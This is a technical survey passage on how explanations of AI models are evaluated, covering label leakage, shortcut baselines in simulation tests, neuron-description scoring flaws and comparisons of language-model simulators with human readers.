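Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. If all but one leak, the score can be high even though the explanations are trivial. For example, a simulator might be right 60% of the time without explanations and always right when the explanation states the answer without giving reasons. The leaking group then has a gain of 0.40 and adds 0.20 to the adjusted score.

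This also happens in practice. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) generated some explanations from the target model's answer alone. These explanations had an adjusted score of 0.068, higher than the 0.047 for explanations generated from both the answer and the full input.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the adjustment with deliberately bad explanations. For yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the good explanation was a list of relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. The bad ones either restated the question and answer as a single sentence or just gave the answer, as in "The answer is True." The researchers did the same with ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with explanations written by people. The table compares the adjusted score with their own measure, RORA. The two measures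 have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Explanation | Adjusted score, StrategyQA | Adjusted score, ECQA | RORA, StrategyQA | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.024 | 0.365 | 0.115 | 1.30 |
| Written by people, plus the answer | undefined | 0.373 | 0.119 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | 0.425 | 0.043 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | undefined | 0.506 | 0.038 | 0.025 |

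On ECQA, the adjusted score is highest for the bare answer and lowest for the human explanation. RORA scores the human explanations well above the bad ones, and its scores hardly change when the answer is added to the explanations.

To calculate RORA, the researchers first train a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. They assume that such a model can pick up only shortcuts, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that leak. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The researchers then train an evaluator on all the versions and penalise it for relying on anything that differs between them. The final score is

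$$\text{RORA} = \text{average of } \left[\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the explanation and $y$ the answer. The first probability comes from the evaluator and the second from a model that never sees explanations.

The correction is incomplete, because restating the question and answer still earns a quarter of the human score on ECQA. RORA also measures how much an explanation supports the correct answer, which may not be the answer a target model gave. RORA can therefore filter out empty explanations, but it does not test faithfulness.

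Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by withholding explanations during the test. A "student" model learns to imitate the target model from examples that include explanations, then predicts the target's answers to new inputs without any. In their main experiment, the target model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation marked a tenth of the words. They also tested a trivial explanation that marked the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. If the student could see these explanations during the test, the position of the marked words would reveal every answer. Because it couldn't, a student trained on 1,000 reviews with the trivial explanations predicted the target's answer correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations and 93.9% for one trained with the best explanation method.

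The result applies to a whole method of producing explanations, so a method could do well by this measure and still give a false explanation of a particular answer.

Sia and colleagues do without the simulator. Instead, they use the explanation to edit the input and run the target model on the result. If the explanation is "The dog is an animal", then replacing "The dog is barking at the girl" with "The animal is barking at the girl" should not change the answer. This works only when an explanation states a simple logical relation. For contradictions, the edited sentence should have fit the picture, but people disagreed in 47% of cases. For example, one explanation was that a dog cannot run and sit at the same time, so changing "A dog is sitting on a porch" to "A dog is running on a porch" should have made the sentence fit the picture, but people judged that it still contradicted the picture.

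### Simulators that solve the task themselves

If the target model is usually right, a simulator can predict most of its answers by doing the same task, even without an explanation of the test item or any knowledge of that model.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replicating ConSim, a test that some of them introduced in 2025. ConSim was designed for explanations that describe a text classifier in terms of concepts, each represented by a few words. The simulator reads a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, explanations of those predictions or of the classifier as a whole. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations.

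The researchers used six sets of texts, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies to be sorted by occupation. They chose the texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong. Besides concepts, they tested word weights and free-text reasons. The simulators were four open models with between 8 and 15 billion parameters.

The replication broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods for finding concepts, but the explanations made little difference to scores. For three of the four simulators, average scores were between 0.64 and 0.68 with or without explanations, and even concepts, the most helpful type, usually added only one to three percentage points. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations.

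A simulator that had only the task description and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several sets of texts. Since the classifier was wrong about half of the texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it has to match some of the classifier's errors. If it matches all of the classifier's correct predictions and a share $e$ of its errors, then

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e = 0.7$$

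and $e$ is 0.4. If it misses any of the correct predictions, it must match more than 40% of the errors. It did this without seeing a single prediction by the classifier. The simulator and the classifier may both have misread the same ambiguous texts, and some of the "correct" labels may have been wrong.

Poché and colleagues propose a "shortcut hypothesis": the simulator mostly relies on what it already knows about the task, and explanations cause only small changes. Several findings support it:

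- Any two versions of the prompt, including the one with only class names, led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts.
- On film reviews from IMDB, simulators with only the class names chose the correct label over 90% of the time. They matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, which is what a simulator would achieve by judging the reviews itself and ignoring the classifier.
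- Very different explanations earned the same score. For a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another described it as the opposite of "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Both had an average score of 0.712.
- Explanations helped most on sets of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more trouble choosing a label by themselves.

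Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when the simulator's own answer differed, generally lowered scores. Unclear instructions were therefore not the whole problem.

None of this proves that the simulators ignored the explanations. An explanation can influence a prediction without changing it, for example by supporting the prediction the simulator would have made anyway. The explanations may also have contained too little useful information to help even an ideal simulator much. Poché and colleagues think it more plausible that the test is flawed than that each type of explanation failed separately, but they don't rule out the second possibility.

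The result may not hold for stronger simulators, because none of those tested had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning. ConSim's test is also harder in one respect than the one by Mayne and colleagues, where the explained case closely resembled the new one. In ConSim, the simulator has to predict how the classifier will treat a new text using explanations of unrelated texts.

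### Explanations that reveal hidden class names

ConSim guards against this shortcut in some versions of the test by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to use the examples and explanations to learn which label stands for surgeons, and without either it can only guess.

Scores improve much more with explanations in this version, but Poché and colleagues suspected that the explanations were helping in the wrong way. They tested this with a baseline called "classes-as-concepts", in which the only concept for each class is the class's name. When the simulator can see the class names, the explanation is that the classifier predicted "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". This is useless, and the average score was within 0.002 of the score without explanations. When the names are hidden,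 the same explanation links "Class_0" to "surgeon", which reveals what the label means.

With hidden names, classes-as-concepts beat every real method, scoring on average 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. Yet it contains no information about how the classifier decides that someone is a surgeon, or when that decision is wrong.

The real explanations may still have been more informative than the baseline. A list such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" might both reveal the hidden label and identify words that the classifier relies on. But the test cannot separate these two contributions, and no method scored high enough to show that its explanations offered more than the class name. Hiding class names in the explanations would not solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies dentists almost as well as "dentist" does.

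### Scoring neuron descriptions by counting marks

Tests of neuron descriptions have a related weakness. In a fuzzing test, a language model reads a description and decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit it. Chen examined how well a rule could do on these tests using only the way the items were built, without the description or the words in the texts. Chen used stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects feature descriptions and their scores. The main sample was 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 small.

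A typical test had 20 texts that activated the feature and five that did not. In each activating text, the software marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the text's highest. The other texts had no activations to determine the marks, so the software calculated the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating texts, rounded it up and marked that many tokens in each non-activating text.

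More tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the maximum, so the non-activating texts ended up with more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. If the activating texts in a test average 3.2 active tokens, every non-activating text gets exactly four marks, while most activating texts might get one or two. A rule that answers "no" to texts with four marks and "yes" to all others will nearly always be right.

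The first two rules in the table count marks in this way. They depend on how many marks the non-activating texts received, which a language model taking the test does not know. The next two rules avoid this requirement by assigning "yes" to every text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the same test.

| Test data | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Balanced accuracy of language models |
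|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | Number of marks known | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Number of marks known | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 new features | Number of marks not known | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Number of marks not known | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The last difference rests on only 27 tests, so it is too uncertain to show that the rule did better. The stored tests didn't record which tokens had been marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by running a version of the scoring software. That version also reproduced the order of the items in each stored test, which makes the reconstruction credible, although nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version the website used.

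Simulation tests, in which a model predicts the activation of every token, have similar flaws. Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small are usually 17 tokens long, and the ninth token has the strongest activation in 91% of the activating texts. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, the five excerpts with the highest activations come first in each file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for simulations by GPT-4, which was not given the order.

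### Levels and rankings

A high score, such as a balanced accuracy of 0.84, is not evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can reach 0.97 on the same items. However, the rule's success does not show that the language models used the same clues. Chen found that neither of the two scoring models was less likely to accept an activating text when it had as many marks as the non-activating ones. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. It may have used the position of the marks, though those texts may also have been harder to judge.

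To remove the clue, Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of text had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is no better than guessing, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The new test was needed to show that the marks probably had not inflated Llama's original score.

A clue that raises every feature's score by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, so its effect on rankings has to be checked separately. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, to score 49 features. Jev scored each feature on Neuronpedia's stored texts and on new texts cut at random positions, where the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The ranking from the stored texts also had a correlation of 0.51 with how well the ninth-token rule did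 on each feature. Under a criterion set in advance, the clue would have counted as harmful only if the second correlation had been reliably higher than the first, which it was not.

This is weak reassurance, because the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts when Chen deliberately added a position clue to the texts for half of the features in a similar set. Only one published comparison between two sparse autoencoders could be rescored without the marking clue, and the gap in Llama's scores stayed almost the same. It is unknown whether other published rankings would change.

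Chen also tested whether scorers use the descriptions, by giving them descriptions of other features. On the new texts, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with the right descriptions are lower than many published ones, but it is much clearer that they result from the descriptions.

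### Controls for both kinds of test

The most basic control is to repeat the test without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did to calculate the simulatability gain. A single run without the explanation may be too weak a baseline. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score from any rule that ignores the explanation, including rules that exploit how the items were built.

Shuffling explanations, so that each item gets another item's, tests whether the scorer uses them. If the score stays the same, the scorer is not using their content. But a shuffled explanation can also mislead the scorer, which makes the real one look more helpful than it is. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's texts and descriptions. A version trained without descriptions achieved 83% of the full model's score, whereas giving the full model shuffled descriptions reduced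 its score to 31%. Comparing real descriptions only with shuffled ones would have greatly overstated how much the real ones contributed.

Evaluators of local explanations can use a stricter version, in which the replacement explanation supports the same answer to the same input. Mayne and colleagues did this by swapping explanations between models.

A leakage baseline is an explanation that only gives away the answer, such as "The answer is True" or the name of a hidden class. If it scores as well as the real explanations, the test can't show that they provide reasons. The real explanations may still be faithful, because an accurate explanation can also give away the answer. The evaluator then needs a different test, such as one that changes the input so that knowing the original answer is less useful.

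Finally, evaluators can include more of the target model's errors. The film review classifier that Pruthi and colleagues used was right 93.5% of the time, so anyone who judged the reviews correctly would predict 93.5% of its answers without knowing anything about it. When the researchers asked people to predict its answers, they chose reviews so that the classifier had got half of them wrong, and the same strategy would succeed only 50% of the time. Poché and colleagues also recommend this, and it showed them that their simulators were judging the IMDB reviews instead of imitating the classifier. In tests of neuron descriptions, texts that activate a similar feature serve much the same purpose, because a scorer can't reject them just for being on a different topic.

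Over-sampling errors means the score no longer reflects how well explanations work on ordinary inputs. It also does not ensure that a simulator needs information about how the target model behaves to score well. The simulators that scored above 0.7 from class names alone were tested on texts chosen this way.

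## Language models in place of human readers

Early simulation tests relied mainly on people, but some researchers now use language models instead because they are faster and cheaper. This raises the question of whether model simulators give the same results as human readers, and the separate question of whether the results should match.

Whether a simulator should imitate human readers depends on the purpose of the explanation. A bank that explains a rejected loan wants the applicant to understand the decision, so a good score is misleading if the explanation helps a simulator predict the model's decisions but doesn't help applicants. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation contains the real causes of a decision has less reason to use a simulator that imitates people. Suppose an explanation lists the exact weight that the target model gives to each of five factors. It is completely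 faithful, but most people would struggle to turn it into a prediction. It would get a low score from a simulator that imitated them and a high score from one that could do the arithmetic.

A better reader might also use information that no person could understand, such as the target model's raw weights. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) therefore wanted a simulator that benefits only from explanations people can understand.

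Agreement between a simulator and people can also mean several things. If explanations raise people's accuracy from 60% to 70% and the simulator's from 80% to 90%, the gains are equal, but the two may be right about different questions. When choosing between explanation methods, the most important kind of agreement is that the simulator ranks the methods as people would.

Some evaluators rely on earlier evidence that models and people agree. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained small models to imitate a text classifier with the help of highlighted words or phrases. They used the improvement in imitation to estimate how useful the highlights would be to people, citing previous studies that found a positive correlation between the two. That correlation may not hold for other readers or explanations.

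### The ALMANACS test

ALMANACS was an early attempt to compare very different kinds of explanation automatically. Its yes-or-no questions cover 12 topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, hiring and power-seeking. Each topic has 15 templates, each a short scenario with five blanks. In one, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient. The blanks are for the size of the group, who the patients are and what might follow from each choice.

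The questions have no agreed answers, so a simulator can't predict the target model's answers just by solving the task. Mills and colleagues had GPT-4 write several hundred templates per topic and kept the 15 on which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, made the worst predictions.

Each blank has 15 possible values, but the training questions use only some of them. The test questions combine familiar values in new ways and introduce new ones. A simulator might see the target model choose between a pianist and a group of orphans, then have to predict its choice between a billionaire and a group of journalists. This shift is meant to favour explanations that reveal how the model reasons, because a simulator can't do well just by averaging the answers to similar questions.

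The target models were Flan-Alpaca, with 3 billion parameters, and Vicuna, with 7 billion. GPT-4 acted as the simulator. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions from the same template, the probability of "yes" that the target model had given for each, and an explanation of each answer. It then predicted the target model's probability of "yes" for the test question. It received no explanation for the test question, so the answer could not leak that way.

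The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all test questions:

$$D = y \log\frac{y}{\hat{y}} + (1 - y) \log\frac{1 - y}{1 - \hat{y}}$$

Here $y$ is the target model's probability of "yes" and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability. A perfect prediction scores 0. With natural logarithms, predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives a score of 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.09.

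The researchers tested four kinds of explanation. One was a similar question to which the target model had given a clearly different answer, and another was the target model's own reasoning. The other two listed the 25 words or word fragments ranked most important by either the model's attention or integrated gradients, a method based on how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Lower scores are better.

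| Prediction method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with contrasting questions | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with the model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with words chosen by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with words chosen by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

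No method reliably helped, though some improved results on individual topics. The most notable improvement was on flattery, where contrasting questions lowered the score for Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's own reasoning raised the score on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27, but the average distance between predicted and true probabilities stayed at 0.12. A few confident mistakes probably caused the rise, since this score penalises them heavily.

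The explanations suggest some reasons for the failure. For a question about whether to postpone production of a medicine, the attention method listed fragments such as "post", "pon" and "would", which reveal little about how the model will answer other questions. The models' own reasoning covered the case at hand but not how the answer might change in a different one.

### Explanations known to be true

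A null result like this can occur because the explanations contain nothing useful or because the simulator can't use even a good explanation. To tell which, an evaluator needs a control with explanations known to be true and relevant. If the simulator improves with the control explanations, its failure to improve with others is evidence against those others. If it doesn't improve with the control explanations, the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

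Nobody has a complete, true explanation of a real language model's answers, so Mills and colleagues built an artificial target model that follows a simple formula:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each phrase in a blank has a score $s_i$, and each blank has a weight $w_i$. In one scenario, the weights are 1.05, 0.32, 1.20, 0.08 and 0.01, and the phrases score −0.02, −1.19, 1.48, −2.35 and −0.72. The weighted sum is about 1.18, so the model answers "yes" with probability 0.76.

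Without explanations, GPT-4's predictions of this model had a divergence of 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always predicting the average. Describing in words which blanks mattered most and which phrases favoured "yes" reduced GPT-4's divergence to 0.30, and giving the actual weights and scores reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use an accurate explanation in this format.

The control provides weaker evidence about the four methods in the main test, because its known-true explanations described the whole model as well as each answer, whereas those methods supplied only local explanations. The artificial model was also simpler than a real one, and GPT-4's predictions of it had far more room to improve. A closer control would give the simulator only local explanations of a language model with a planted, known cause for its answers.

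Even the complete formula did not guarantee a correct prediction. In one published example, GPT-4 calculated a weighted sum of −1.24 and converted it to a probability of 0.775. A negative sum always gives a probability below 0.5, and the correct value here was 0.22. The explanation was sound, and the error was entirely GPT-4's. In cases like this, a simulator with better arithmetic would measure the explanation more accurately, even if it resembled people less.

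### People and GPT-4 on the same questions

Mills and colleagues also gave part of the test to ten paid labellers, who each worked for 40 hours. The labellers predicted Flan-Alpaca's answers on five topics, using the same ten examples that GPT-4 saw. They responded to 1,848 prompts based on 375 questions, with and without the different explanations. Before starting, each labeller had to pass three easy questions on which the explanations did help.

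Across the five topics combined, no explanation method clearly helped either people or GPT-4. The researchers count this as evidence that the automated test is useful, but it is fairly weak, because two readers who both gain nothing will appear to agree, whatever the reasons. A stronger test would include some explanations that help people and some that don't, and check whether the automated test distinguishes the two.

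People and GPT-4 seemed to differ on the hiring questions. People did better with the model's own reasoning or with lists of important words, while GPT-4 did equally well with and without them. GPT-4 also predicted Flan-Alpaca better than people did on nearly every topic and with nearly every kind of explanation. Mills and colleagues infer that the automated test is more likely to miss an explanation that would help people than to pass one that wouldn't. They recommend using it alongside human studies, not as a replacement.

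### Self-explanations read by people and by models

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested explanations on 28 people and two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. The target models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and generated explanations, either as a chain of thought or as a justification after the answer. The people and the two reader models then predicted a target model's answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

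The human readers saw only GPT-4's explanations, for 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which might be due to chance. The average gain was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These gains are not comparable, because only the models could decline to answer. Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong prediction, so a model could raise its accuracy just by answering more often. People who had no idea still had to choose "yes" or "no", and would be right about half the time.

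The seven follow-ups differed in how they were written. Three came from language models asked for a question whose answer they could confidently guess from the original one. The other four made a specific change:

- A changed assumption: "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about whether a president would visit if France had one instead of a king.
- A related term: "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
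- A different quantity: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- Added context: a question about whether an animal is a good pet now says that it is a large wild tiger.

The table shows changes in percentage points. The figures for people combine both kinds of explanation, and those for GPT-4.1 cover GPT-4's chains of thought.

| Follow-up question | People: accuracy | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: share of questions answered |
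|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | −2 | +20.5 | +20.8 |
| Written by GPT-4 | +1 | +14.9 | +15.1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0 | +18.0 | +18.9 |
| Changed assumption | +4 | +18.6 | +24.2 |
| Related term | +4 | +15.1 | +14.4 |
| Different quantity | +2 | +23.4 | +26.9 |
| Added context | +6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by almost as much as the share of questions it answered did. With a coin toss in place of each declined answer, its average gain would have been about 7 points instead of 16. That is still more than people gained, but the gap is much smaller than in the published averages.

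Explanations helped people most on follow-up questions with added context, but gave GPT-4.1 almost no benefit there because it already answered 96% of the time without one. An evaluator who chose follow-up questions by how much explanations helped the model would have dropped the kind on which people improved most. However, the differences between kinds were small for people and are based on only 100 predictions per kind.

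Some of the published figures for the models are also inconsistent. With the justifications GPT-4 wrote after answering, GPT-4.1 is listed as getting 56.1% of the related-term questions right, although it answered only 52.8% of them. The table's figures for chains of thought are consistent to within about a percentage point.

The models' individual predictions agreed only modestly with people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as people on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, the more capable model, agreed with people no more often, averaging about 57% over the seven kinds of question in both rounds. If people and models each said "yes" half of the time, they would agree on 50% of questions by chance, so even 60% agreement would be a kappa of 0.2.

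Explanations also made people more confident, which a simulator's accuracy does not measure. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. One participant abandoned a correct prediction about whether GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. An explanation that makes users much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm, and only a study with people can detect this.

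### Recognising a model's summaries

*Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used a recognition task because predicting a long text word for word is impractical. The observer, an 8-billion-parameter model called Selene 1 Mini, saw three news articles with one-sentence summaries by the target model, DistilBART. It then read a new article and had to pick DistilBART's summary from five candidates. The other four were summaries of the same article by Llama 3 8B, Flan-T5 and a person, and a human summary of a different article.

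In some versions, the three examples also included the sentences or phrases that had influenced DistilBART most. Urban found these by removing parts of each article and measuring how much less likely DistilBART became to produce the same summary. Urban did not test the influence of single words. The table shows how often Selene chose correctly.

| Test | No explanation | Two top sentences | Two top phrases per selected sentence | Chance |
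|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 6.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3 examples labelled as wrong | 11.4% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 20% |
| Llama 3 candidate removed | 32.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% | 25% |

The explanations did not reliably improve performance. Selene did far worse than chance in the main test because it chose Llama 3's summary about 84% of the time. Llama 3 wrote longer, more detailed summaries, and Selene had been trained to judge the quality of text. In one case, Selene described the target model's style as concise and free of embellishment, then picked the longest candidate. When Urban removed Llama 3's summaries, Selene chose the human-written ones most often.

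Accurate explanations could point to the wrong candidate. For an article about a police raid, the most influential phrases included "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16". DistilBART shortened this to "three teenage boys", while Llama 3 repeated the ages. An observer looking for the highlighted words would wrongly choose Llama 3.

Without a control that uses explanations known to be true, the result can't show whether the explanations or the observer failed. A suitable control might be to tell Selene that DistilBART writes short summaries and replaces names and ages with general descriptions. If Selene still chose Llama 3, it would be unfit for the task. Urban recommends studying descriptions of style in future work. The thesis also had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have recognised DistilBART's summaries or found the highlighted sentences useful.

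### Long outputs, experts and current simulators

Both comparisons with people used yes-or-no questions, so they are weak evidence about whether people and models would agree on explanations of a long report or a computer program. For outputs like these, a reader has to predict some property, such as the conclusion or tone, and the choice of property could affect people and models differently. Urban's task is closer to open-ended writing, but the summaries were only one sentence long.

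The human readers were paid labellers in one study and student volunteers in the other, and neither study used specialist material. An explanation of a diagnosis may help a patient but tell a doctor nothing new, so a simulator's agreement with students is poor evidence that it would agree with doctors.

The simulators in these comparisons, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer simulator may make fewer mistakes when applying an explanation, which would help researchers measure what the explanation contains. It may also need explanations less, which could make its results less like people's.

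## Local and neuron-level evaluation compared

The evaluator has to decide what the reader of an explanation should predict and how to check the prediction, whether the reader is a person or a language model. These choices differ for neuron descriptions and local explanations. The table compares the usual simulation test for each.

| | Neuron description | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the simulator predicts | The neuron's activation on a text | The target model's answer to a changed input |
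| Where the true values come from | Activations recorded while the target model reads the text | New runs of the target model on each changed input |
| Test items for one explanation | Usually ten to 100 texts, often with a prediction for every token | Usually one to ten changed inputs |
| How evaluators choose the items | They take texts with strong activations and add random ones | They edit the input, write a related question or find a similar record |
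| What counts as a cause | Nothing, unless the evaluator also changes the activation | A change to the input that changes the answer |
| What a high score supports | The description predicts the neuron's activity on texts like those in the test | Explanations of this kind help to predict answers to changes like those in the test |

### Finding the true values

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a neuron description as an approximation of a function that takes an input and returns an activation. Any text can therefore be used to test a description, because running the target model on the text gives the neuron's true activation. One run gives activations for every neuron at every token, so evaluators can test thousands of descriptions on the same stored texts.

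An evaluator can also compare rival descriptions of a neuron on the same test inputs and pick the best one without running the model again. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of pets. The test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three. Intersection over union is 2/3 for the description "dog", 3/3 for "pet" and 3/6 for "animal".

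A single rejected loan application can't show whether the model rejected it because "the applicant wrote casually" or because "the loan is for a vacation", since both explanations fit. Testing each explanation requires a separate edit to the application and new runs of the model.

The model's answers also vary between runs, whereas its activations on a fixed text normally stay the same. In CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues therefore collect 30 responses for each version of a prompt. With five to 15 edits, one investigation needs 150 to 450 new responses. They put the cost of a complete investigation at roughly $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used CHIVE with ten responses per version. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the smaller sample raises the standard error of the difference in its rate between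 two versions from about 13 percentage points to about 22.

At these prices, choosing the edits may be a bigger problem than paying for them. Some evidence comes from *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a set of more than 2,000 artificial functions for testing automated descriptions. Language models ran each function on inputs of their choice and then described it. Some functions returned a high value for words related to one concept, such as arachnids. GPT-4 tended to try simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car" first, which reveal little about such a specific concept. Its descriptions scored 0.56 when it had to think of every word itself and 0.89 when it started with a list of ten words, two of them related to the concept.

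Evaluators of neuron descriptions can find relevant inputs by searching stored texts for those that strongly activate the neuron. No equivalent search exists for local explanations, because nobody knows how the model will answer an edited prompt until someone has written the edit and run the model on it.

### Grading a single explanation

Suppose an evaluator tests one explanation on ten counterfactuals. With the explanation, the simulator corrects three of its predictions and gets one wrong that it had got right. Its accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, which would be a large gain if it held up.

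An exact sign test shows how easily this could happen by chance. The six predictions that stayed right or stayed wrong do not count. If the explanation had no real effect on accuracy, each of the other four would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The probability of a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{4}{3} + \binom{4}{4}}{2^4} = 2 \times \frac{4 + 1}{16} = 0.625$$

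A useless explanation would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided more than half the time. If corrections and errors continued at the same rate, the evaluator would need about 50 counterfactuals, with 15 corrections and five new errors, to lower $p$ to 0.041.

A good simulator makes the problem worse, because if it already predicts seven of the ten answers correctly, even a perfect explanation can correct only three. The lowest possible value of $p$ is then 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. For $p$ to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, an explanation has to correct at least six predictions without making any correct ones wrong.

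Most published tests have far fewer items per explanation. Mayne and colleagues pair each explained case with one counterfactual. Karvonen and colleagues take at most two true and two false claims from each investigation, so an explanation that corrected all four predictions would still have a $p$ of 0.125. Published gains are averages over hundreds or thousands of explanations, so they can show that a model's explanations tend to help, but not which ones are faithful.

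Questions about the same prompt are also not fully independent. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests its models on 200 questions from 72 prompts, about 2.8 per prompt. If results for questions about the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions would give about as much information as 106 independent ones. The paper does ensure that no training question shares a prompt with a test question.

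Small samples are also a problem for neuron descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual scores changed greatly when they drew new texts. But evaluators can fix this by adding more stored texts, and most of the extra work is running the simulator. For a local explanation, there may not be 50 sensible edits to make. A short question has only a few details to change, and large edits can turn it into a different question the explanation was never meant to cover.

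### Right in general, wrong about one text

A neuron description tested on thousands of texts can still be wrong about the one text an auditor wants to understand. Suppose a neuron in a lender's model activates on 1,000 applications, responding to formal wording in 950 of them and to the mention of a graduate degree in the other 50. The description "formal wording" is right for 95% of these applications, but it is wrong if the auditor is examining one of the other 50.

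Suppose an auditor looks only at surprising decisions, which make up 2% of the 950 cases where the description is right and 40% of the 50 where it is wrong. The description is then right on 19 surprising decisions and wrong on 20, so its accuracy on them is 19/39, or about 49%.

The fall depends on the assumption that unusual activations and surprising decisions tend to occur together. If surprising decisions were equally common in both groups, the description would still be right about 95% of the surprising decisions. The auditor would be misled about the other 5%, and couldn't tell from the overall score which cases those were.

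In FIND, GPT-4 wrote a description with this fault. The function returns about 9.7 for low inputs and about 0.7 for high ones, with most of the drop between 4 and 7. GPT-4 described the two levels correctly but placed the drop between −6 and 0. For an input of 3, its description gives 0.7, while the true value is about 9.7. GPT-4 had tested an input of 5 and received 8.05, which contradicts its description.

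GPT-4's description is still accurate to within 0.1 for 244 of the 257 whole numbers from −128 to 128. FIND scores numeric descriptions by dividing the average squared error by the average squared value of the function, and counts a result below 0.1 as a success. The description scores about 0.04 over all 257 numbers, so it would pass despite being badly wrong for an input of 3.

Schwettmann and colleagues also planted exceptions in some functions. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The evaluator, a language model, reads a description of the function and tries to pick the matching example out of three, such as "Germany, Berlin" rather than "Germany, Europe" or "ruby, red". It does this ten times, and two of the ten correct examples come from the exception.

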